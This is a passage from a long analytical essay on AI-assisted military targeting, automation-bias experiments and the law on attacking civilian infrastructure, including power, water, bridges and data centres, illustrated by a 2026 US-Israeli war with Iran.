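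Patterns of harm alone cannot show how long anyone spent reviewing a file. The report attributes only some of the harm to software. It also cites overly broad definitions of military objectives, the use of heavy weapons in populated areas and, in many cases, deliberate attacks on civilians. Slower recommendations would do little to restrain an attacker who wants to cut off a city's heating.

### Experiments on trust in machine advice

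More time helps only if reviewers use it to question the recommendation. Researchers look for automation bias and also for the opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, which is rejecting good advice because it came from a machine.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal version 2024) describes the largest experiment with a national-security task, which involved about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm offered an opinion after the participant answered, and the participant could then switch answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was right and whether they described it as extensively tested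 or still in testing.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Among those advised by the AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI apparently increased people's reliance on it. Switching was not always a mistake, however, because half the advice was designed to be right.

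Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9 percent. Those percentages are shares of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated error rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

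This is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training made the difference. The cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice, while the public scored 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but people were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the public had taken the test three years earlier. Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

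The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. That would be sensible if the description were honest, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Presumably, a misleading statement about testing could influence trained officers too.

Cadets and members of the public both kept their own answer after correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, although some may have been confident in that answer rather than averse to AI. Aversion can also be deadly. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

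*Black Box Warfare* tested 2,015 serving members of Israel's forces on decisions closer to real targeting. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military decision support system and ran two experiments. Shereshevsky (2026) describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias.

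These results are strong evidence against the assumption that soldiers always defer to machines. They are weaker evidence that review works, because they measure willingness to approve a strike rather than skill at spotting a bad one. Extra detail helps only if it is correct and independent, and three supporting facts about a substation may all come from one old report. A short experiment also cannot reproduce the conditions of reviewing the hundredth file of a night shift. The reviewer's own attitudes may also matter. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) says the paper's tables link vengefulness towards the adversary to higher approval rates.

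*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a third military experiment, in which AI advice had no detectable effect. The researchers showed 81 Australian trainee officers video clips of a person approaching friendly troops, sometimes with a weapon and sometimes with a phone or camera. Some clips had labels like those an image-recognition program would add, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to whether participants shot when they should have. The researchers had warned participants that labels could be wrong, and the participants apparently relied on what they saw for themselves.

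A reviewer of infrastructure targets often cannot check a recommendation by looking at an image. The Australians could look for a rifle, and the cadets could compare a wing with a guide, but a photograph does not show which customers a substation supplies. Aversion to AI advice may therefore offer less protection here than in the experiments, because a sceptical reviewer has nothing else to look at.

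The experiments also did not test whether people noticed a problem when the system gave no warning, which matters greatly for infrastructure. Kahn and colleagues measured only what people did with wrong advice. If a program's output omits the fact that a substation powers a waterworks, the reviewer has no false statement to reject and has to think of asking what the substation supplies.

### Advice from language models

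Chatbots pose another problem because they can explain a wrong answer fluently. Shaw and Nave studied this in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which reports three experiments with 1,372 participants who were not military personnel. They answered reasoning questions designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, not knowing that the researchers had set it to give either correct answers or confident wrong ones.

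*Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (Wharton Executive Education, 2026) reports that people who consulted a chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot raised people's confidence even though about half its answers were wrong.

In the third experiment, half the participants received a small bonus for correct answers and were told immediately whether they were right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that the bonus and feedback together raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20 to 42 percent. Targeting staff seldom get such feedback. Someone who approves a strike on a pumping station may see a picture of the crater the same day but never learn how many people fell ill as a result.

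There is less evidence about language models in targeting itself. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) compares different models' targeting decisions in simulated crises, but it includes no human decisions for comparison and does not test how people would review the models' choices. A former senior military official told Defense One (*The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, 2026) that, because of the rush to deploy, measures to keep users sharp or to monitor how the tools affect them may not be in place. An official at the AI company Anthropic said the company's main worry was that it had not validated its model for compiling target lists.

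### When software advises on proportionality

A commander can use a program's forecast of how much water an attack would cut off to help judge whether the attack is proportionate. A program that labels the attack "proportionate" replaces that judgment. Some legal scholars argue that such a program is unfit for its purpose even if its answers usually look sensible, because it substitutes something else for legal reasoning.

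A learning system assesses a new attack by comparing it with cases in its training data, whereas the law requires a judgment about this particular attack. If a dialysis clinic opened beside the waterworks last week, that may be the most important fact in the decision, yet the data may contain nothing like it. Somebody would also have to decide how much civilian harm the program should accept for a given military advantage. Finally, these scholars regard the weighing of lives as partly a moral judgment, which calls for someone who understands what a death means.

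The disagreement is about whether the proportionality rule concerns only results or also how people reach a decision. If only results matter, a program that led to less civilian harm than commanders' own decisions would be an improvement, and some writers think developers could build in cautious limits. If the rule requires a person to weigh the harm, better average results do not satisfy it. The wording of Article 57 favours the second view, because it places the duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

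Academics and officers in the 2019 survey disagreed widely about how many deaths were acceptable, so critics of such software should not overstate the reliability of the human judgment it would replace. But an officer can explain a decision and change it when a colleague points out an overlooked clinic, while a commander who adopts a program's recommendation may have no reason to give except that the program produced it.

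Software that only supplies information can still shape a decision by determining which questions reach the commander. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) describes a situation in which aircraft have minutes of fuel left and an AI has highlighted one building on a screen. The commander can still say no, but by then the search for alternatives has ended.

Dorsey and Bo trace this problem through the whole joint targeting cycle. Armed forces carry out much of their duty to take precautions through the routine steps of that cycle, so software that takes over some of those steps can displace human judgment well before final approval. Cognitive bias, system error and speed can then combine to distort oversight. Reviewers who trust the system are less likely to look for its errors, and time pressure makes those errors harder to find. The case study relies on reports about Israeli operations, so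 it shows how this could happen better than it shows how often it does. Dorsey and Bo propose that regulators give these systems the attention they have given autonomous weapons.

### The case for faster analysis

Human planners working without AI also produce unworkable plans. In a simulated battle that the US Air Force ran with Canadian and British operators in 2025, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 percent of these were workable. AI systems took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best system's options were workable, according to the Air Force's Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The results of an earlier round were less favorable to AI. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes,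 but not all of the software's options were workable. One type of error was proposing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

"Workable" here refers to tactical soundness, not legality. Still, a program can search thousands of records in seconds without tiring, and may find the one report that a barracks has its own generator. Faster analysis could protect civilians if staff spent the time saved on harder questions.

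Suppose the six reviewers in the earlier example use three of the four hours per substation to collect records, and software cuts that to 30 minutes, so each check takes 90 minutes. If the team still handles 12 substations a day, it has 30 reviewer-hours to spare, or two and a half hours per substation for calling an engineer, looking for a less harmful option or debating the forecast. If its commander raises the quota to 32 a day, the additional checks use up all of that time.

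The benefit therefore depends on somebody limiting the number of targets. It also depends on reviewers seeing the evidence behind a recommendation, including its age and gaps, and having sources that the software has not used. Reviewers also need practice without the software, since people who always start from its answer may lose the skill to notice a bad one. Greater accuracy does not remove these needs. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied, presumably because they had stopped expecting mistakes.

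Shereshevsky doubts that armed forces will choose restraint. IHL permits attacks on military objectives but does not require them, and in the past armies left many lawful targets alone partly because they lacked the staff to find them. In his example, a human team identifies 100 targets a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that such capacity could lead to far greater destruction even if every strike were lawful. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky accepts that even without AI, a deeply hostile army might destroy as much as it could. The argument applies especially to electricity networks, where individually lawful strikes can together cause a blackout.

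### Fixed sites and the choice to hurry

Speed matters when the target is a rocket launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, but a power station does not move, so reviewers can do most of their work before anyone proposes a strike.

Suppose a region has 300 substations, bridges and waterworks that an army might use. At 12 a day, the six reviewers could study them all in 25 working days. Before a strike, they would still have to confirm the facts that change quickly, such as whether the radar is there. If that takes 20 minutes per file, the team could update 144 files a day. It could then work quickly and still review carefully, because it would have done most of the review in advance.

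Human review becomes difficult when the prepared target files run out. The former official who spoke to Defense One said that after about two weeks of any conflict, forces work through their target list and start demanding new targets. Nobody has studied these new targets, and they arrive when the pressure is greatest. Software can refill the list within hours, but each new substation needs four hours of checking that software cannot do.

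A commander may reasonably accept a shorter check when an attack is urgent, as when an enemy column is about to cross a bridge. Most attacks on a power network have no such deadline. If a commander sets a quota of 120 substations a day and the reviewers have 24 minutes for each, the reviewers may be doing everything they can. But the duty of feasible verification also binds the commander who set the quota, and a lack of time does little to justify a shorter check if the attack could have waited.

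## The Iran war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to O'Connor's Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, the American targeting system, and the total reached 13,000 after a month. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) gives more than 13,000 over 38 days, almost exactly the time until the ceasefire of 8 April.

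The 13,000 targets in 38 days average about 340 a day. If each target needed the four-hour check from the earlier substation example, about 170 reviewers working eight-hour days could keep up. A large military can supply that many, and planners had probably studied many of the targets before the war, so the total alone does not show that reviewers rushed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs American operations in the Middle East as head of US Central Command, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. That is the speed of the software, and it does not show how long people spent checking the results.

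### The school in Minab

A strike on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives more than 170 deaths, mostly of students, and NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* attributes a similar figure to local authorities. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation. The New York Times, which Klare cites, had reported months earlier that investigators had found the United States responsible.

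Press reports attribute the strike on the school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. An outdated file would also mislead an analyst working without software, and ignoring a warning is a human failure. The published accounts do not make clear whether over-reliance on AI means that a program proposed the school as a target, or only that people trusted an old entry because a modern system displayed it.

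Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He warned that AI could speed up such errors if it simply copied existing procedures, and he thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. An investigation kept secret for nine months does little to reduce that risk.

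Press TV's *How US-Israeli war machine used AI and flawed intelligence* (2026) makes the much broader charge that AI-driven targeting contributed to attacks on schools, hospitals and other civilian facilities throughout the first 40 days. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, so this is one side's claim. The press reports on Minab support part of the claim for that strike but are not evidence about the others.

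### Water, power and a bridge before the ceasefire

Iran said on 7 March that American strikes had hit a desalination plant on Qeshm, an island near the Strait of Hormuz. The next day Bahrain reported an Iranian strike on one of its water facilities. Terra Daily's *Iran says water supply restored to thousands cut off after US strikes*, an AFP report, describes the second attack as apparent retaliation for the first.

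Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage for about a fifth of the world's oil. On 21 March President Trump threatened to hit Iran's energy infrastructure unless Iran fully reopened the strait within 48 hours. He then postponed the attacks twice, by five days and by ten, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026).

On 2 April American forces struck a bridge on the route between Tehran and Karaj. Iranian state media said at least 13 people died. Trump wrote that the military had not even started destroying what was left in Iran, and added, "Bridges next, then Electric Power Plants!" On 7 April he warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight". The two governments agreed to a two-week ceasefire the next day.

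In June, Iran's deputy energy minister gave the fullest figure for damage to the power system, reported in Anadolu's *İran'da, ABD-İsrail saldırılarında elektrik santrallerinin*. The deputy minister said that the attacks between 28 February and 8 April had heavily damaged more than 7,000 megawatts of generating capacity and that engineers had since restored more than 2,500. Iran has about 100,000 megawatts in total, so roughly 7 percent was heavily damaged, and perhaps 4,500 megawatts was still out of use.

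That is a small share compared with the almost 88 percent that Iraq lost in 1991. But Iran already had frequent power cuts in summer, when air conditioning raises demand, and a power system with no spare capacity has to cut off some users when it loses even a few percent. The figure measures damaged equipment, not how many homes or hospitals lost power or for how long.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with Trump's post. If American forces had not begun attacking power stations by early April, most of the damage must have been caused by Israeli attacks or strikes on other targets nearby, or have occurred in the last few days before the ceasefire. The figure could also be too high, since the Iranian government has an interest in reporting heavy losses. The deputy minister did not identify the damaged stations, so outsiders cannot check the number against satellite images or judge what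 each station supplied.

### Reservoirs in June

In the early hours of 10 June, during the ceasefire, American strikes hit two water reservoirs in Sirik, a town in southern Iran, and cut off drinking water to nearly 20,000 people. The regional water company said it repaired the network in less than 12 hours. If the interruption lasted no longer than that, the loss was at most 10,000 person-days, far below the 2.32 million in the earlier example of a thirty-day power cut.

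Iranian officials called the attack a war crime. The United States said it struck because Iran had shot down an American Apache helicopter over the Gulf. That may explain the timing of the attack, but not why a reservoir would be a military objective. The quick repair reduced the harm, but it does not show whether the reservoirs were the intended targets or were hit by bombs aimed at something else.

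### Bridges, power and desalination in July

Iran and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding in June, but it collapsed in early July. ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) describes two rounds of American strikes in retaliation for Iranian attacks on commercial ships. From 11 July, American forces struck Iran every night for almost two weeks.

The strikes first hit radar installations, launch sites and munitions stores along the coast. The Washington Post's *Trump's infrastructure strikes leave Iran's economy battered* reports that the range of targets then widened. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, counted at least six bridges and tunnels hit around the port city of Bandar Abbas. Iranian state-linked media reported damage to communications lines, a railway station and a desalination plant elsewhere in the south. Strikes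 also hit a rail line in a province bordering Turkmenistan, far from the Strait of Hormuz.

On 17 July Iran's energy ministry asked people in the southern provinces to use less electricity because of extreme heat and "attacks on power infrastructure". Associated Press' *Iran acknowledges 'attacks on power infrastructure', urges people to use less electricity* (2026) calls this Iran's first such acknowledgement. That must mean the first of the July campaign, since the deputy minister had given figures in June for the earlier damage. The ministry did not specify whether the attacks had hit power stations, transmission lines or other equipment. By that morning Iran's health ministry had counted at least 38 dead and more than 400 wounded in the July strikes, but it did not link those casualties specifically to attacks on infrastructure.

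The same night's strikes brought down a tower at Chabahar, a port on the Gulf of Oman that handles trade for Afghanistan. Iran said the tower oversaw commercial shipping. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shared a picture of the collapse and presented the strike as part of the American effort to control the strait. Both descriptions could be accurate, because people in a tower that watches merchant ships can also pass the ships' positions to a missile crew. Whether anyone in this tower did so is a question of fact, and neither government published evidence with its claim.

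U.S. Central Command's account left much of this out. *U.S. Concludes 13th Night of Strikes on Iranian Military Targets* (2026) listed command centres, drone storage, communication networks, coastal surveillance sites and maritime capabilities. The list covers only one night, so the omission of the previous week's strikes is not a denial. But it includes "communication networks" under the heading of military targets without indicating whether civilians also used them. The coalition's press releases in Iraq and Syria similarly named only the military use of a site.

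Choukeir and Abouhassira (2026) reported in *US and Iran attack infrastructure, raising fears of escalation* that Iran answered the bridge strikes on 17 July by hitting a power and desalination plant in Kuwait. Kuwait relies on desalination for nearly all its drinking water. The plant might have been a military objective if, for example, it supplied an American base, but retaliation did not make it one. The attack could not be a lawful reprisal either, because Kuwait had not bombed Iran's bridges. If the March attack on Bahrain's water facility was also retaliation, that purpose would not justify it.

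### From August to late November

Trump stopped the nightly strikes on 24 July, but the pause was short. Iran attacked an American base in Jordan and commercial ships in the following days. By 31 July Trump was seriously considering strikes on energy targets, according to Axios' *Trump considering strikes on Iranian energy targets within days* (2026). CBS News' *U.S., Israel preparing to bombard energy-related targets in Iran, sources say* (2026) describes a joint plan with Israel but says no final decision had been made. An Iranian security official threatened to strike Israel's critical infrastructure and American energy facilities in the region in return.

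On 2 August Trump announced another round of strikes. There was then no military action for about a month. ABC13 Houston's *US says it's hitting targets in Iran as hostilities flare again* (2026) reports that fighting resumed at the end of August and that American forces struck again on 1 September, after what Central Command called attempted attacks on shipping and American troops. Iran fired missiles and drones across the region. According to the Associated Press's *US military completes latest strikes on Iran* (2026), Tehran vowed retaliation after a hit on a "wedding home" killed five people.

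Senior Trump aides wanted to avoid escalation before the congressional elections on 3 November, according to *Trump aides, fearing a midterm rout, push to keep Iran war 'quiet'* (Bose, Pamuk and Slattery, 2026). In October the fighting was largely at sea. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* reports that American forces disabled a cargo ship that they said was trying to run their blockade, and that two container ships sank after missile strikes.

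By late November there was still no settlement. Iran continued to attack American forces and the few tankers that entered the strait. The United States had not carried out the threat to destroy Iran's power stations and bridges as a class, but it had struck individual bridges and energy sites and could resume those strikes at any time.

### Possible military use and civil unrest

American officials defended the attack on the Karaj bridge by arguing that Iran could use the bridge to transport missiles, drones and other military material. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that Hegseth had made the same argument to Trump about roads in general.

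Military traffic is a sound reason to attack a bridge, but almost any bridge that can carry a lorry "could" be used for it. That possibility might satisfy the Pentagon manual's loose wording on future use, but not Schmitt's requirement of reliable evidence. Officials may have had intelligence that missile convoys would use this bridge and had no other road, but they did not cite any in their explanation.

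Top aides also argued that destroying power stations could cripple Iran's missile and nuclear programmes. That might be true of a station that supplies a missile factory, but not of one that supplies homes and a cement works.

A White House official offered a third justification, that destroying power stations could provoke civil unrest and so make it harder for Iran to build a nuclear weapon. This is the weakest of the justifications, because it relies on civilian suffering to achieve its aim. It also depends on a guess about how a frightened government would treat its nuclear programme. Current and former military officials cautioned that the law does not permit strikes merely to force negotiations or send political signals.

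The official's remark could weaken the case even for strikes that have a proper military reason. If American aircraft destroyed a station that supplied a missile factory, a court asking whether the civilian harm was incidental could treat the remark as evidence that someone in the government wanted that harm.

The military case for striking the bridges near Bandar Abbas was stronger. Three American officials said the July strikes were meant to force open the strait and to destroy capabilities the United States would want gone before more complex operations (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Exclusive-US strikes on Iran strengthen Trump's options for new escalation, officials say*). Trump had not ruled out a ground assault on Iran's coast or islands. An army planning a coastal landing has reason to destroy bridges that enemy reinforcements would cross.

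How definite that advantage was depends on how serious the plan was. If commanders were preparing a landing, isolating the area could be a major advantage. If the strikes only kept an option open for a president who might never choose it, the advantage is closer to the hypothetical kind that the law excludes. *As US strikes bridges in Iran, it targets a water desalination plant* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, describes the same strikes as backing up Trump's threats to hit infrastructure in order to pressure Tehran, so the president may have wanted the bridges destroyed for a different reason than the planners did.

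### Ambassador Waltz's defence and the reply

After the April ceasefire, Trump threatened to "knock out every single Power Plant, and every single Bridge, in Iran" if its government refused his terms. Michael Waltz, the American ambassador to the United Nations, defended the threat on three Sunday talk shows. Schmitt, Tess Bridgeman and Ryan Goodman quote and answer him in Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz's Defense of Potential Law of War Violations*, relying mainly on the Pentagon's own manual.

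Waltz mainly argued that attacking infrastructure with a clear history of military use is not a war crime. On this view, any infrastructure that Iran mixes with military activity, or uses to move military hardware, is a legitimate target. He also said the grid powers Iran's war economy, and that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force with large business interests, controls 40 to 50 percent of that economy. When asked whether Trump was prepared to destroy every power plant and bridge, Waltz replied that all options were on the table.

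The three lawyers accept that a bridge the army is using, or a power station it relies on, will usually be a military objective. But past use counts only as evidence of present or future use. Waltz's argument could at most justify attacks on some Iranian bridges, but the threat was to destroy all of them.

An order to destroy every bridge or power station would be unlawful in several ways. It would include objects that the attacker knows, or should know, are civilian. If crews made no attempt to distinguish these from military objectives, the attacks would be indiscriminate. The order would also leave no room for precautions, because planners could not choose a less harmful target or disable a power station for a week instead of destroying it.

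The proportionality argument is the most persuasive. Each further power station destroyed brings less military advantage and causes more civilian harm. Early strikes might cut power to missile factories and command posts. The last strikes would destroy remote stations of little or no military use, which by then would be the only ones still supplying hospitals and pumps.

The war-economy argument fails even on the generous assumption that the IRGC controls half the economy, because attacks on the other half would still need a justification. IRGC ownership is also weak evidence that something is a military target, since the IRGC may control universities too. According to a reply in Just Security, Schmitt and Bridgeman reject attacks based purely on an object's contribution to the economy. Goodman also signed the reply, although he wrote the main academic defence of attacking war-sustaining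 objects. Someone can therefore accept the disputed American doctrine that allows such attacks and still find that it does not cover a threat this broad.

Waltz also pointed out that Iran hides military equipment in civilian areas and attacks homes and hotels in the Gulf. Those violations do not release the United States from its own duties. It also could not call the threatened strikes reprisals, because a reprisal must aim to stop the enemy's violations, and Trump and Waltz had made clear that the strikes were meant to make Iran accept a deal.

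The three lawyers also argue that the threat itself may be a crime, because the law forbids threats of violence whose primary purpose is to terrorize civilians. This is harder to establish because Trump tied the threats to negotiations, so a defender could argue that their main purpose was to influence the Iranian government. A prosecutor could answer that the threats were meant to influence the government by frightening its people. A court would have to decide whether that makes terror the primary purpose or only a means.

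The reply condemns a threat against every bridge and power station, and the July strikes hit some of them. The threat is evidence of purpose, but it does not prove by itself that the attack on a particular bridge near Bandar Abbas was unlawful.

### A narrower case for striking the grid

Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and military lawyer who teaches at Duke University, wrote *There may be legal basis for striking parts of Iran's electrical grid* (2026) the day after Trump's warning about a dying civilization. Dunlap calls that rhetoric seriously wrong but argues that, depending on the facts, the law could permit attacks on some or even many Iranian power plants.

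Central Command had said that Iran was launching drones and missiles from crowded parts of Dezful, Isfahan and Shiraz. Dunlap suggests that cutting the electricity could hamper these launches with less danger to civilians than bombing the neighbourhoods. The argument holds only if the launches depend on the grid. A drone crew with a lorry and a generator could keep launching while the nearest hospital lost power.

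Dunlap would prefer attacks that stop a power station from supplying electricity without destroying its generators, such as cyberattacks or strikes on transformers, substations and transmission lines. This would be especially important at Iran's one nuclear power station, where damage to the reactor could release radiation. However, Dunlap describes some of these parts as hard to replace. An attack that spares the generators but burns out transformers that have no spares could leave a city without power for months.

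The more serious disagreement is about later harm. Dunlap argues that attackers do not have to consider remote harms, and cites the Pentagon manual's example of patients who die "very soon after the attack" when a hospital loses power. The three lawyers would count reasonably foreseeable harm even if it is indirect. The phrase "very soon" comes from an illustration, so it is weak support for a general time limit. If planners treated it as one, they would count the patients on ventilators but could leave out people who fell ill three weeks later from untreated water.

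Dunlap also considers the American doctrine on war-sustaining objects correct and would apply it to stations that power the IRGC's businesses. He sees reprisals as another possible basis, but not in April, while the two sides were negotiating. But both essays require evidence about particular facilities, and neither supports destroying the whole grid.

### Whether the military ran out of targets

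One claim about the war is that American forces used up their targets and then turned to infrastructure. O'Connor reports that Cooper told senior officials in July that the list of designated targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". The original account, Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), gives a different order of events and a narrower meaning to Cooper's remark.

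| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 March | Trump says there is "practically nothing left" to target in Iran |
| 21 March | Trump threatens Iran's energy infrastructure over the Strait of Hormuz |
| 2 April | American forces strike the Karaj bridge |
| 15 July | Trump says strikes on power plants and bridges will come the next week without a deal |
| 16–17 July | Strikes on bridges and energy sites in southern Iran |
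| Week of 20 July | Cooper reports that targets are mostly exhausted and advises stopping |
| 24 July | Trump withholds approval for that day's strikes |
| 31 July | After new Iranian attacks, Trump considers strikes on energy targets |

Trump made the March remark to Axios (2026), and The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump* reported the threat of 15 July. Cooper's warning came after the bridge strikes, so it cannot explain why they began. It also concerned only the two-week campaign around the strait. Cooper told officials that about 20 percent of the targets designated during Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the opening campaign, had not been struck. Axios does not identify these targets, which may include power stations or bridges.

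Cooper's reported response to the shortage also counts against the simple version of the story. The admiral treated the shrinking target list as a reason to stop and did not ask for more bridges to strike. He saw no point in continuing the strikes of the previous two weeks unless Trump decided to return to major combat operations and finish the remaining targets.

The March remark fits the theory better, because the Karaj strike followed three weeks later. But a president's boast about success is weak evidence of what was on a classified target list, and when he made it, American and Israeli officials were preparing for at least two more weeks of strikes. The July plans for energy strikes also came after Cooper's warning, but by then Iran had attacked the base in Jordan and more ships, which is another possible explanation for the escalation.

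Political pressure explains the sequence more directly. Trump threatened energy infrastructure in March, bridges and power stations in April, and both again in July, each time linking the threats to the strait or to a deal. On 31 July he predicted that the Iranians would eventually say "we just can't take it anymore". Schmitt observes in Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* that five months of air supremacy had caused extensive destruction but had not made Iran comply. When strikes on missiles and ships fail to change a government's behaviour, its opponent is tempted to look for targets whose loss would hurt the country more.

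Faster targeting may have helped create that situation even if it wasn't used to select any bridge. A force that strikes 1,000 targets in a day runs out of prepared targets sooner, and its leaders then have to decide what to do next. In July they ran short after about two weeks, which matches a former official's estimate to Defense One for conflicts in general. Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a London defence research institute, said in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster tempo put commanders under "greater pressure to create targets more quickly".

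Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. The events of July support the second claim more clearly than the first, because they show a fast campaign reaching its limits but not that software added civilian infrastructure to make the target list longer.

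### What is public about the software's part

There is good evidence that AI helped select targets in Iran. Senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to Klare. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) cites press reports that AI generated hundreds of target recommendations, located and ranked the targets, and evaluated whether attacking them would be legal. If the last detail is accurate, some users saw a program's legal assessment before they had a lawyer's, though it is unknown how much weight they gave it.

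Maven also included Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, which the Washington Institute describes as an additional "reasoning layer" within the system. The Wall Street Journal, cited by NOTUS, reported that the military used Anthropic's software to plan thousands of bombings in the opening phase. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) notes that Trump had by then told federal agencies to stop doing business with the company. Anthropic had refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous attacks. The Pentagon said it did not want to eliminate human oversight but would not let a supplier set conditions.

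"Planning thousands of bombings" could mean that a language model summarized intercepted messages, compared two reports about a warehouse, simulated a battle or proposed the warehouse as a target. The same uncertainty applies to Grok, the other chatbot that the government has linked to Maven. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*, takes a government court filing as an admission that Grok enabled strikes, but Grok could have done so without recommending targets.

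Some uses of AI did not involve choosing targets. Faster threat warnings, for example, could save aircrews, and the head of the US Air Force's special operations command said AI had cut the time needed to send them to cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

No public evidence shows that software recommended attacking the Karaj bridge, the Sirik reservoirs, the bridges around Bandar Abbas or any damaged power station. The reports about Maven and the language models describe the campaign in general, and most predate the July strikes. Since American forces relied on Maven throughout the campaign, they probably used it at some stage of the infrastructure attacks, if only to match aircraft to targets. That inference does not establish who or what first proposed each target.

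Early in the war, Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that Congress did not have enough detail to know whether a person was always involved in approving strikes, and that he was not seeking it. Rob Wittman, another Republican on the committee, was confident that a human always made the decision. Both may be right, but Wittman's confidence is weaker evidence if the committee has not seen how strikes are approved.

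At least one human decision in the July campaign is on record. Axios' *Trump ordered military not to conduct strikes in Iran Friday* (2026) reports that Trump approved a strike plan every afternoon for two weeks and that the military carried each one out within hours. A president approving a night's plan with dozens of targets isn't expected to study each bridge, so the checks on individual bridges had to happen earlier, among analysts, lawyers and commanders.

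The bridges are on ordinary maps, so finding them did not require AI. The government has not published what its analysts found about military traffic, alternative routes or civilian use for the bridges it struck.

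## Data centres and cloud services as targets

Software that recommends targets needs computers, and armed forces rent many of theirs from companies that also serve banks, hospitals and shops. The Pentagon buys cloud computing from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. An Israeli intelligence unit reportedly kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off its access in 2025. If a targeting program runs in a commercial data centre, the enemy may have lawful grounds to bomb the building, and an attack would also cut off services to the other customers.

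Armed forces rent commercial cloud services because their sensors produce more data than their own servers can process, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). Commercial providers also tend to have better technology and can supply it faster. In *Bombing Clouds*, a paper for the ICT4Peace foundation, Buzatu (2026) therefore expects military and civilian computing to become more mixed.

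### How shared computing works

A data centre is a building full of servers, with its own cooling, generators and network connections. A cloud provider rents out the servers' capacity. Software divides each server into several "virtual machines" that behave like separate computers, so a bank and a food-delivery firm may share hardware without knowing it. The provider can also shift work between buildings to balance demand or shorten delays.

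Providers group their sites into regions and divide each region into *availability zones*, which are physically separate data centres. If one zone fails, another can take over, often within minutes, as long as the customer has arranged to keep a copy there.

Many cloud customers have not backed up their data at another site. According to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*, Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, automatically keeps copies of cloud storage files at several sites, but customers who rent virtual machines have to make their own backups or pay for a backup service.

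The design protects against a fire or power cut in one building. It works much less well when an attacker hits several sites in the same region. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) makes this point about the strikes on Amazon.

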